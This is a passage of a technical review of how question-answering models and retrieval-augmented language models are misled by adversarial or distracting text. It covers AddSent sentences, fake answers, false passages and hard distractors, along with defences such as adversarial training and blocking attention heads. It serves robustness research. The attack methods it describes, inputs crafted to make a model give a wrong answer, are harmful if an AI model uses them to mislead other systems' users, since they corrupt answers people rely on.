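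Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, blame the training data. In most SQuAD examples, the answer is in a sentence structured much like the question, so a model that relies on this similarity seldom gets a wrong answer in training. Because the loss is then low, training doesn't push the model to check whether the names and numbers also match.

The errors fit this account. Of 100 sentences that misled the BiDAF ensemble, 75 had a changed name, 17 had a changed number or date, and 33 had an antonym. Some had more than one kind of change. In one example, the question was how Kenya curbs corruption, the added sentence was about Tanzania curbing corruption, and the model answered "corruption".

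The BiDAF ensemble was more likely to keep answering a question correctly if the question shared an exact phrase with the original paragraph. Of the questions it still answered correctly, 41.5% had four consecutive words in common with the paragraph, compared with only 21.0% of those it now got wrong. AddSent has to change at least one word of the question, which often breaks up such a phrase in the added sentence. The original paragraph still has the phrase intact, so the true sentence remains the better match for the question.

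Models were fooled less often on short questions, for a similar reason. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the models' successes and 11.8% of their failures. Changing one word of a short question can make the added sentence irrelevant to it, but changing one word of a long question leaves most of its words in the added sentence.

This protection depends on SQuAD's workers having repeated phrases from the paragraph in their questions, so an added sentence probably misleads the reader more often when the person asking hasn't seen the text.

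Words shared with the question explain only part of the drop, though. In another version of AddAny, Jia and Liang used only common words, which excluded the question's less common ones, and the four readers' average score still fell to 46.1. A search through thousands of word combinations can evidently find odd strings that disrupt a particular network without resembling the question.

### Training on the added sentences

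Jia and Liang then tried to fix this by training on such sentences. Having people correct a sentence for every training question would have cost too much, so they used only the first three steps to generate the sentences. They trained BiDAF from scratch on SQuAD plus these examples, and trained a second copy on SQuAD alone.

| Test (F1) | SQuAD only | SQuAD and added sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Original paragraph | 75.8 | 75.1 |
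| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSent, sentence first, new fake answers | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The training almost removed the problem on AddSent itself, but nearly all the benefit disappeared on the version in the last row, which makes two superficial changes. The added sentence comes at the start of the paragraph, and the fake answers are different, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" for a question about a person. The reader had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject a small set of familiar fake answers.

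Wang and Bansal changed the training data so that a model could not recognize the added sentence by its position or its fake answer. Their program, AddSentDiverse, inserts the sentence at a random place in the paragraph. It takes the fake answer from another SQuAD question whose answer has the same type, so a fake answer in one example may be the right answer in another. Examples with an added sentence made up a fifth of the training data. They tested a stronger version of BiDAF that includes pretrained, context-dependent word vectors.

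| Test (F1) | SQuAD only | With AddSent examples | With AddSentDiverse examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paragraph | 84.7 | 83.8 | 83.5 |
| Sentence at the end | 42.5 | 79.6 | 77.0 |
| Sentence at the start | 41.5 | 52.0 | 77.5 |
| Sentence at a random place | 40.5 | 59.0 | 76.0 |
| Sentence at the start, new fake answers | 42.0 | 46.9 | 77.1 |

The more varied examples raised F1 by about 35 points wherever the sentence stood, but lowered it by about one point on ordinary SQuAD. The middle column helps separate the effects of the two clues that Jia and Liang had changed together. Moving the sentence from the end to the start lowered F1 by 27.6 points, and changing the fake answers as well lowered it by only another 5.1, so the model had relied mainly on position.

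Wang and Bansal also used WordNet, a dictionary database, to give the model information about which words in the question had a synonym or an antonym in the paragraph. With ordinary training, this raised the AddSent score by only 2 points. Combined with the varied examples, it raised the score to 78.9 and brought the score on ordinary SQuAD back to 84.5. They concluded that SQuAD alone has too few examples in which noticing an antonym affects the answer.

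All these tests use the same method to build the added sentence, so a reader could do well by learning to ignore any sentence that looks like the question with a few words changed. This might not help with other kinds of distractor.

Later work with ELECTRA, a newer pretrained model, suggests that this kind of overfitting isn't limited to older networks. In *Power in Numbers* (2024), ELECTRA trained with one added sentence at the end of each paragraph did very well when tested with exactly one sentence there. Its F1 was below 35 with two or more sentences at the end, and below 26 with sentences at the start. Training with four or five added sentences per paragraph kept F1 above 75 for up to five sentences at the end, and above 70 for most tests with sentences at the start. However, F1 stayed below 40 when the test put only one sentence at the start, and the paper leaves the reason open.

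### BERT and later readers

BERT came out a year after AddSent, and several groups have since run it and its successors on the same test. *QAInfomax* (2019) and *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) both include results for BERT-Base. In *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019), Yang, Cui and colleagues tested BERT-Large. The most recent F1 scores are from *Look Within or Look Beyond?* (2025), in which Liu, Xu and colleagues tested RoBERTa and OPT-13B. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was pretrained on about ten times as much text. OPT-13B is a much larger model, which they fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples.

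| Reader | Source | Original SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | *QAInfomax* | | 51.0 | 63.4 |
| BERT-Base | *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* | 88.5 | 54.0 | 64.8 |
| BERT-Large | Yang, Cui and colleagues | 91.4 | 61.0 | 71.1 |
| RoBERTa-Large | *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* | | 72.3 | 79.3 |
| RoBERTa-Base | Liu, Xu and colleagues | 89.9 | 71.1 | |
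| RoBERTa-Large | Liu, Xu and colleagues | 92.4 | 77.7 | |
| OPT-13B | Liu, Xu and colleagues | 78.6 | 63.7 | |

BERT-Base, the model inside BERTserini, loses about 34 points on AddSent, not much less than the 39 lost by the average 2017 model, although BERT-Base starts from a higher score. BERT-Large matches people on ordinary SQuAD but loses 20 points on AddOneSent, where people lost 3.4. RoBERTa-Large does much better, scoring 77.7 on AddSent, close to the human 79.5. But the human figure is artificially low, and the 2025 scores may be slightly too high. RoBERTa-Large scored 5 points lower in 2020, possibly because the 2025 test didn't take the worst result for each question.

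Better scores on ordinary SQuAD don't guarantee better resistance to added sentences. Yang, Cui and colleagues compare BERT-Large with KAR, an older reader that uses WordNet. KAR scored 8 points lower on ordinary SQuAD but about a point higher on AddOneSent. KAR may have had an advantage because AddSent also takes its antonyms from WordNet.

Bandel and colleagues offer a possible reason why larger models rely less on shared words. SQuAD contains few examples where shared words point to a wrong answer, and larger models may be better at learning from rare cases. On 3,000 new sentences, the large version of RoBERTa had 8% lower perplexity (a measure of error in predicting words) than the base version for probable sentences and 33% lower for improbable ones. Fine-tuning their ELECTRA readers for six passes through SQuAD 2.0 instead of one improved accuracy on unanswerable questions with high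 overlap by only about one point.

Yang, Cui and colleagues also tried a different kind of adversarial training, which shifts the word vectors slightly in the direction that most increases the loss and trains the reader to still give the right answer. This raised BERT-Large's F1 by 2.5 points on AddSent and by 1.0 on ordinary SQuAD. A similar method, applied during pretraining in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, raised BERT-Base's score on AddSent by 6.4 points. Both gains are much smaller than the 35 points from Wang and Bansal's examples. This makes sense because the method teaches a reader to keep its answer when the input changes slightly, while AddSent exploits the opposite fault, failing to notice that a small change in wording has changed the meaning.

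In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) reran the test with ELECTRA-Base, which scored 85.5 EM on ordinary SQuAD and 68.9 on AddSent. Training on a mixture of ordinary and AddSent examples raised these scores to 90.0 and 88.4. A method that contrasts the right answer with other names of the same type raised them further, to 90.7 and 89.9.

These last figures are hard to trust. The training mixture included 10,570 ordinary SQuAD examples, the exact size of the development set that AddSent's questions come from, so the reader may have trained on the test questions. Adding misleading sentences to the training data slightly lowered ordinary SQuAD scores in the two earlier experiments, but here the score rose by 4.5 points. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh also didn't move the sentence or change the fake answers, so their test couldn't detect the overfitting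 that Jia and Liang found.

Large language models that answer from a few examples in the prompt may be less vulnerable. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) tested three of them on AddDoc, which adds whole paragraphs that share many words with a HotpotQA question. AddDoc had been very effective against models fine-tuned on HotpotQA. But with the added paragraphs, F1 rose from 53.9 to 54.6 for Llama 2 70B and from 50.3 to 51.7 for Llama 2 13B, and stayed at 58.0 for Mixtral.

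These models are larger than BERT and were not fine-tuned on HotpotQA, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference protected them. OPT-13B is about as large as the smallest of them, and it still lost 15 points on AddSent after fine-tuning on SQuAD. Fine-tuning on a reading test may therefore teach even a large model the shortcut, but OPT-13B is also an older model and was evaluated on a different test.

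### Learning where the answer usually is

The retrained BiDAF had learned that the last sentence never contains the answer. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed in *Look at the First Sentence* how easily BERT learns this kind of rule. They fine-tuned BERT-Base on only the 28,263 SQuAD training questions whose answers are in the first sentence of the paragraph, then tested it on the full development set.

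| Training examples for BERT-Base | F1 |
|---|---|
| All 87,599 | 88.6 |
| Random sample of 28,263 | 85.1 |
| 28,263 with the answer in the first sentence | 37.5 |
| The same, with each paragraph's sentences shuffled | 81.9 |
| The same, with a correction for position | 81.6 |

The reader trained on questions answered in the first sentence did as well as usual on development questions of the same kind, with an F1 of 85.8, but scored 12.1 on all the others. BERT's input includes a vector for each token's position, so in this training set the reader could use position alone to rule out most of the paragraph. Shuffling the sentences breaks this pattern, but it would also hurt performance on questions that depend on more than one sentence.

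Ko's group preferred a correction that works only during training. It adds a bonus to the first sentence's tokens before the softmax:

P(start = i) ∝ exp(log pᵢ + g · bᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the reader's own probability for token *i*, and bᵢ is 1 for tokens in the first sentence and 0 for the rest. The network learns the size of the bonus, g, for each example. The average was 7.4, which multiplies the weight of every first-sentence token by about 1,700. Because the bonus already accounts for everything position can predict, the reader can lower the loss further only by learning which words in the sentence answer the question. At test time, the system drops the bonus and uses pᵢ alone. When g was fixed at 1, the multiplier was only 2.7, and F1 reached just 42.2.

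Position isn't a serious problem for a reader trained on all of SQuAD. About a third of the answers are in the first sentence, and BERT-Base scored 88.7 on those and 88.6 on the rest. Position can become a problem when the training data are assembled differently. Distant supervision, for example, commonly marks the first place where the answer string occurs, which probably shifts the labels towards the start of the text. On Natural Questions, a BERT reader trained on 40,000 first-sentence examples scored 56.8, compared with 78.8 for one trained on the full set. Correcting for position bias raised the lower score to 72.8.

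### Are the added sentences too artificial to matter?

An encyclopedia is unlikely to mention an NBC division of Central Park. Real paragraphs seldom contain two sentences that are nearly identical except for the names, and nobody chooses Wikipedia's sentences to produce a particular model's worst answer, as AddSent does with its own. A system that read randomly chosen paragraphs would hardly ever encounter such sentences, so a weakness that appears only on them would cause few errors.

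But a search engine that uses BM25 ranks paragraphs by the question words they contain, so the reader gets the part of Wikipedia that most resembles AddSent's sentences. A search for the ABC question will favour paragraphs about television, distribution and divisions, and some of those will be about other broadcasters. Wikipedia also has many series of articles that state the same kinds of fact about different seasons, countries or companies. The BERT reader made much the same mistake as the readers in Jia and Liang's test when it took its answer about Super Bowl 50 from an ordinary Wikipedia paragraph on Super Bowl XXXVII.

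A real paragraph is usually a weaker distractor than one of AddSent's sentences, but the reader processes many more of them. If each wrong paragraph independently had a 2% chance of containing a span that outscores the right answer, the chance that at least one did so would be 17% with nine wrong paragraphs and 86% with 99. The true figure for 99 would be lower, because paragraphs further down the ranking share fewer words with the question and a system can also use the search scores. Even so, distractors that rarely cause errors in a single paragraph can cause many across a long list of results. The search may also miss the true answer, which AddSent always leaves in the text, and the reader can then give a wrong answer with high confidence.

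Training BERT-Base on retrieved paragraphs without an answer improved its results on Open-SQuAD. This would be surprising if search results seldom misled the model, so it supports the view that the weakness matters in practice. None of these studies checked whether readers that do well on AddSent also do well on Open-SQuAD, so we can't use a reader's AddSent score to estimate how many of its errors on Wikipedia have this cause. An advantage of training on retrieved paragraphs is that they aren't all produced by the same recipe, so they give the reader fewer accidental clues, such as a fixed position or a familiar fake answer.

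## Which retrieved passages mislead large language models?

Large language models still make mistakes when search results include a plausible wrong answer. In tests of seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, adding one highly distracting passage to the correct one lowered accuracy by 6 to 12 percentage points. Unrelated text usually lowers accuracy much less, and the order of the passages matters little when there are only a few. Models also readily repeat false statements. When given only a single false sentence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 gave its wrong answer more than 98% of the time.

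These models read all the passages as one text. Many of the experiments use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and none includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may be harder to mislead.

### Four kinds of unhelpful passage

A passage can fail to answer a question in several ways. For "When was Abraham Lincoln born?", the answer is 1809, and a search might return any of these:

| Kind of passage | Example |
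|---|---|
| Random text | A list of Android versions and their release dates |
| On the topic, without an answer | "Lincoln practised law in Illinois." |
| With a plausible wrong answer | "Robert Todd Lincoln, the president's eldest son, was born on August 1, 1843." |
| Contradicting the true passage | "Abraham Lincoln was born in 1815." |

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, use the fact about Lincoln's son as an example, and the others are invented.

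Researchers don't always distinguish these kinds of passage. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) calls any high-ranking passage without the answer "distracting", whether or not it suggests a wrong one. Other groups have a language model write the misleading text, which may be more convincing than anything a search of Wikipedia would return. Two studies can therefore report very different drops in accuracy for equally robust models because they used different passages.

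### Measuring how much one passage distracts

Amiraz and colleagues give a model a question and one passage that doesn't answer it. The prompt tells the model to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage lacks the answer. The distracting effect of passage *p* for question *q* is the probability that the model doesn't do this:

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

If the model gives "NO-RESPONSE" a probability of 0.3, the distracting effect is 0.7. The measure takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write an answer.

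One weakness of the score is that it is also high when a model ignores the instruction and answers correctly from memory. Amiraz's group argue that this affects all passages for the same question about equally, so the scores can still rank them. Their argument is weaker when they apply the same cutoffs to every question, calling passages above 0.8 hard distractors and passages below 0.2 weak ones.

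Researchers tested whether the score predicts real errors by placing a distractor next to the correct passage for questions from Natural Questions and averaging the results over both orders of the two passages.

| Model | Accuracy with the right passage only | Points lost with a weak distractor | Points lost with a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
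| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon 3 3B | 78.5 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.1 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 80.9 | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4 | 2.0 | 8.7 |

Hard distractors lowered every model's performance much more than weak ones did, so the score is informative even when the right passage is present. Larger Llama models lost less, but the 70B model still lost 5.9 points.

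The group also compared sources of distractors on 4,700 questions from four question sets. Some distractors came from searches of Wikipedia, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the rest in four styles. The most distracting style, on average, gave a wrong answer with a disclaimer, for example that something "may have" happened. The least distracting style gave facts about a related subject, like the birth date of Lincoln's son. SQuAD-trained readers often took names and dates from sentences about the wrong subject, and newer models seem to make this mistake less often. The newer models have more trouble when a sentence is about the right subject but doesn't assert the answer.

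For example, one question is which film has the song "On the Road Again". The answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*, but one of Claude's passages mentions a mistaken belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. This passage had a distracting effect of at least 0.97 for all three 3B models, between 0.31 and 0.44 for the 7B and 8B models, and only 0.04 for Llama 3.3 70B. Falcon 3 3B gave the wrong film even with the right passage in its prompt.

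Amiraz's group conclude that distraction depends mostly on the passage and little on the model, because passages rank in much the same order across models. The example suggests, more narrowly, that the order may be similar, but a passage that misleads a small model can be almost harmless to a large one.

Better search doesn't stop irrelevant passages from misleading the model. Those near the top of the results distracted it more than those further down, and adding a ranker made the top ones even more distracting. This is probably because passages that the search wrongly ranks highly also look relevant to the model. BERTserini had the same difficulty with paragraphs that BM25 ranked highly.

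Hard distractors are also common. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) found at least one hard distractor in the top ten results of dense retrievers for more than 60% of questions. They write that these passages reduce accuracy on all those questions. However, a hard distractor doesn't always cause an error. With the top five passages from their best retriever, Qwen 2.5 7B still answered about 70% of questions correctly.

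### Can random text help?

In a 2024 experiment, Cuconasu's group gave four small models the right passage for each of 10,000 questions from Natural Questions, then added other passages. When the right passage stood directly before the question, one distracting passage lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 56.4% to 42.8%. One random Wikipedia passage lowered it to 48.6%, but surprisingly, 14 random passages raised it to 58.6%. MPT 7B improved from 21.5% to 29.3% with four random passages, while Falcon 7B didn't improve.

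Random text also helped when the researchers added it to ordinary search results. Llama 2 scored 18.7 with four retrieved passages, and adding 15 random ones raised this to 25.3. Even sentences made of random words helped. The researchers tentatively suggested that a model's attention can become too concentrated on a few tokens, and that more text spreads it out.

The low starting scores suggest another explanation. Llama 2 failed on almost half the questions even when the only passage it received contained the answer. The prompt asked for at most five tokens, or "NO-RES" if the answer was missing, and the software cut off every response after 15 tokens, so a model could easily fail by refusing to answer or by starting its response with unnecessary words.

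In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced the original results and then relaxed these restrictions. They used each model's normal chat format, allowed 100 tokens, and removed the five-token limit and the "NO-RES" instruction. The right passage again came directly before the question.

| Model (accuracy) | Original prompt, right passage only | Original prompt, 14 random added | Revised prompt, right passage only | Revised prompt, 14 random added |
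|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

With the original prompt, 73.6% of Llama 3's outputs were placeholders, such as a blank line followed by "(extract max 5 tokens)". These became rarer as the prompt got longer, so adding random text seemed to help the model a lot. With the revised prompt, 14 random passages slightly lowered the accuracy of all five models.

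Mazuryk and colleagues make a strong case that the benefit of random text came mainly from the prompt and the output limit, although Qwen still gained 2.2 points with a third prompt. They tested random text with ordinary search results only under the original restrictions, where it still helped Llama 2. It could conceivably help a well-prompted model with search results too, but their other results give little reason to expect this.

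### Content, length and position

Adding a distractor to a prompt also makes the prompt longer and can move the useful passage. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of content and length. They used 270 questions about 85 long documents, such as reports and research papers. Each question came with its source document alone, or with two or four other documents, either on the same topic or unrelated.

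Each question's unrelated documents were the on-topic documents for other questions, so both kinds were similar in length, at 10 to 40 pages. The position of the source document varied between questions but was the same for every model. A smaller language model graded the answers.

| Documents supplied (accuracy) | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 76.3 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
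| With two unrelated | 76.7 | 72.2 | 72.6 |
| With two on the topic | 73.7 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| With four unrelated | 74.8 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| With four on the topic | 70.7 | 72.6 | 68.2 |

For GPT-5 mini, documents on the topic lowered accuracy by 3.0 points more than unrelated ones with two documents, and by 4.1 points more with four. If content made no difference, a gap this large across both conditions would arise by chance about 1.6% of the time. Length alone had little effect. Four unrelated documents tripled the text, from about 116,000 characters to 362,000, and lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. SQuAD-trained readers without shared normalisation became less accurate when given more than a few paragraphs, so at least this model handles long text much better.

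The evidence is weaker for the other two models. Gemini's scores hardly changed, and Grok did slightly better with two on-topic documents than with two unrelated ones, although it lost 6.2 points with four on-topic documents. Luo and colleagues ran each test once, and a gap of 4.1 points is only about 11 questions. The on-topic sets were also 6% to 11% longer than the unrelated ones. Some of the drop may come from models declining to answer rather than being misled, because the prompt allowed the reply "Not answerable" but the grader marked it wrong.

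*Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki, 2025) reports that the position of useful passages had a small effect on accuracy. The system was tested on MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from two to four passages, and was given five passages, including some distractors. Exact match was 54.5 with the useful passages at the beginning, 53.9 in the middle and 55.7 at the end. The system answers with Flan-T5-XL, an older model, and five passages may be too few for a model to overlook those in the middle.

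Distractors mattered more in the same study. Adding one distractor lowered performance by more than 26% on questions with two useful passages, 13.5% on those with three and 14.4% on those with four. The drop may be largest for two-passage questions because one distractor then makes up a third of the passages. In a simulation where the retriever always found every useful passage, the system scored 56.4 EM with only those passages and 48.1 when distractors brought the total to five. Distractors also lengthen the input, but the passages are short, so the misleading content probably accounts for most of the loss.

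In a 2025 study, Cuconasu's group explained why position may matter even less in real search results. When they moved one useful passage among four weak distractors, Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy ranged from 79.0 to 82.7 and was highest when the passage came last. Hard distractors were also more distracting at the beginning or end than in the middle. Search results contain both useful passages and hard distractors near the top, so moving the top results to the best positions makes the useful passages more helpful but the distractors more misleading.

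Cuconasu and colleagues tested different orderings of the top five passages from real searches, and none did significantly better than shuffling. For Llama 3.3 70B, the five orderings scored between 74.3 and 75.5.

The earlier experiment with Llama 2 shows that the position of the right passage can matter a great deal. With 18 distracting passages, the model scored 37.8 when the right passage was next to the question, 23.5 when it was furthest away and 18.0 when it was in the middle. The newer tests use better models and fewer passages, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the models.

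### How irrelevant text weakens the right answer

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, looked for the cause inside five open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-2 XL. All are base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Before the softmax, a language model gives every possible next token a score called a logit. The researchers measured how the logit of "Berlin" changed when they put different texts before "The capital of Germany is".

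| Text added | Change in the score of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

The sentence about France helps, probably because it gives an example of the task. The sentence about computers lowers the score of "Berlin" by 1.1, even though it doesn't suggest another capital. This cuts the odds of "Berlin" against a word with an unchanged score to about a third of what they were.

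The model doesn't seem to lose its information about Germany. Kukreja and colleagues found that adding irrelevant text left about as much associated information in the vectors for the question's subject. The change happens at the last position, where the model predicts the next token. Components called attention heads bring information there from earlier tokens, and each head divides a fixed total of attention among those tokens.

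The researchers searched for attention heads that attended to the irrelevant text and supported the right answer less than before. They call these intrusion heads. When the sentence about computers is present, these heads shift some of their attention to it and raise the scores of words related to computers. The score of "Berlin" falls mainly because the heads contribute less information from the question, and the copied words do little to lower it directly.

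The group then blocked about ten of these heads, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the added context at the last position. If a head puts 40% of its attention on the context, blocking it removes the context's contribution and multiplies the contribution of everything else by 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67. They selected the heads once for each model, using simple factual questions, and tested the block on four other tasks.

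| Task | Share of the lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|
| School mathematics with irrelevant quantities | 57.3% |
| School mathematics with an irrelevant sentence | 58.5% |
| HotpotQA with other Wikipedia paragraphs | 48.5% |
| PubMedQA with other research abstracts | 63.3% |

These are averages over four of the models, excluding GPT-2 XL. Blocking 20 heads, including some that also retrieve useful information, recovered only 30.5% on average. Replacing the model's whole internal state at the last position with the state from a run without distractors recovered 97.6%, but a real system can't do this because it would need to know which text to leave out.

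The interventions give good evidence that these heads cause part of the damage from irrelevant text in small base models. The explanation may not extend to passages with a convincing wrong answer, because the researchers identified the heads with text unrelated to the question. They also didn't test instruction-tuned or much larger models. Earlier work reviewed in *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found that heads that favour the passage in one case can favour the model's memory when the conflict between the two changes slightly, so blocking a fixed set of heads may not work against contradictory text.

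### When memory and the passage disagree

A large language model that can answer from memory may ignore a correct passage or abandon a correct answer because a passage contradicts it.

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested how often models follow a false passage by putting a false sentence before each of 450 questions. Most of the questions were about creative works, such as who directed a film. With no other instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

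In another version, the conversation contained the model's answer, and the next message mentioned a new source that contradicted it. The share of false answers fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. When the models were prompted to use their own knowledge, the share fell to between 6% and 71% across five models, including Claude, GPT-5.5, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.

Following the sentence can be reasonable. Someone who puts a sentence before a question may want an answer based on it, and a reading test like SQuAD would count that answer as correct. Some questions were also about obscure works, where the model's own answer might well be wrong. But a search tool that finds one false page would give the model much the same input, and the tool's user wants the true answer.

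The models accepted false answers less often for subjects with more Wikipedia page views, whose facts they had probably learned better. In the version with a prior answer, Llama 4 Maverick accepted the false answer for 84.6% of the least-viewed subjects and 53.8% of the most-viewed. In all five models, the odds of accepting the false answer fell by 31% to 40% each time page views rose by a factor of about 2.7.

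*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found that popularity was not the best predictor of whether a passage would persuade a model. Passages were least persuasive about facts that change over time or that people dispute. If this holds for current models, new information changes their answers least where search is most needed. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, how often editors had changed a subject's database entry made no difference. This may be because the questions were about facts that don't change, such as a film's director, and frequent edits to the film's entry don't mean that its director is uncertain.

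Test design also affects how often models appear to keep their own answers when a passage contradicts them. Jeripity Venkata compares a 2021 study, in which models kept their own answer about 47% of the time, with a 2024 study in which they followed the passage about 96% of the time. The 2021 researchers replaced a name in an existing passage, which can leave other details that still fit the original name. The 2024 researchers used fluent new passages that supported the false answer throughout. This could explain the difference, but the two studies also used different models.

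Retrieval can be risky even when a model can answer correctly from memory, because the model may do worse with a poor passage than with none. Dado and colleagues saw this happen with Falcon3 10B and tried to predict when it would. Statistics about the question's words didn't help at all. Predictors that also used the retrieved passages and the model's answers did much better, and retrieving only when these predicted a benefit gave better results than always retrieving.

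### Old failures in newer models

A system that reads all the passages together no longer has to compare separate answers with incompatible scores, as SQuAD-era systems did. But it still has the main weakness that AddSent exposed: text written to resemble the question can cause large drops in performance. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee and colleagues tested reasoning models with either a random document or a misleading text that a language model had written for the question. They removed any text that would help answer it.

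| Model | MuSiQue: no distractor | Random | Written | SealQA: no distractor | Random | Written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 | 65.6 | 65.1 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 | 60.4 | 51.2 | 41.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 | 60.4 | 53.4 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.0 | 64.0 | 22.2 | 54.4 | 50.2 | 41.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 50 points on MuSiQue but less than 2 on SealQA, another test of answering from retrieved text, so one test isn't enough to judge how robust a model is. Random documents also lowered the scores of DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-120b by between 7 and 11 points on these two tests, more than in most of the other recent experiments, so random text isn't always harmless.

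Giving the models tools, such as a search engine and a calculator, improved results when the input was clean, but with distractors the models did worse with tools than without them. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that accepts a false lead early may use it to choose its next search, which then returns more misleading text. The original BERTserini searched once per question, so its errors couldn't spread this way.

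When distractors were present, accuracy also fell as the models' reasoning got longer. Longer reasoning may give the models more chances to build on misleading text, but they may also reason longer about questions that already confuse them.
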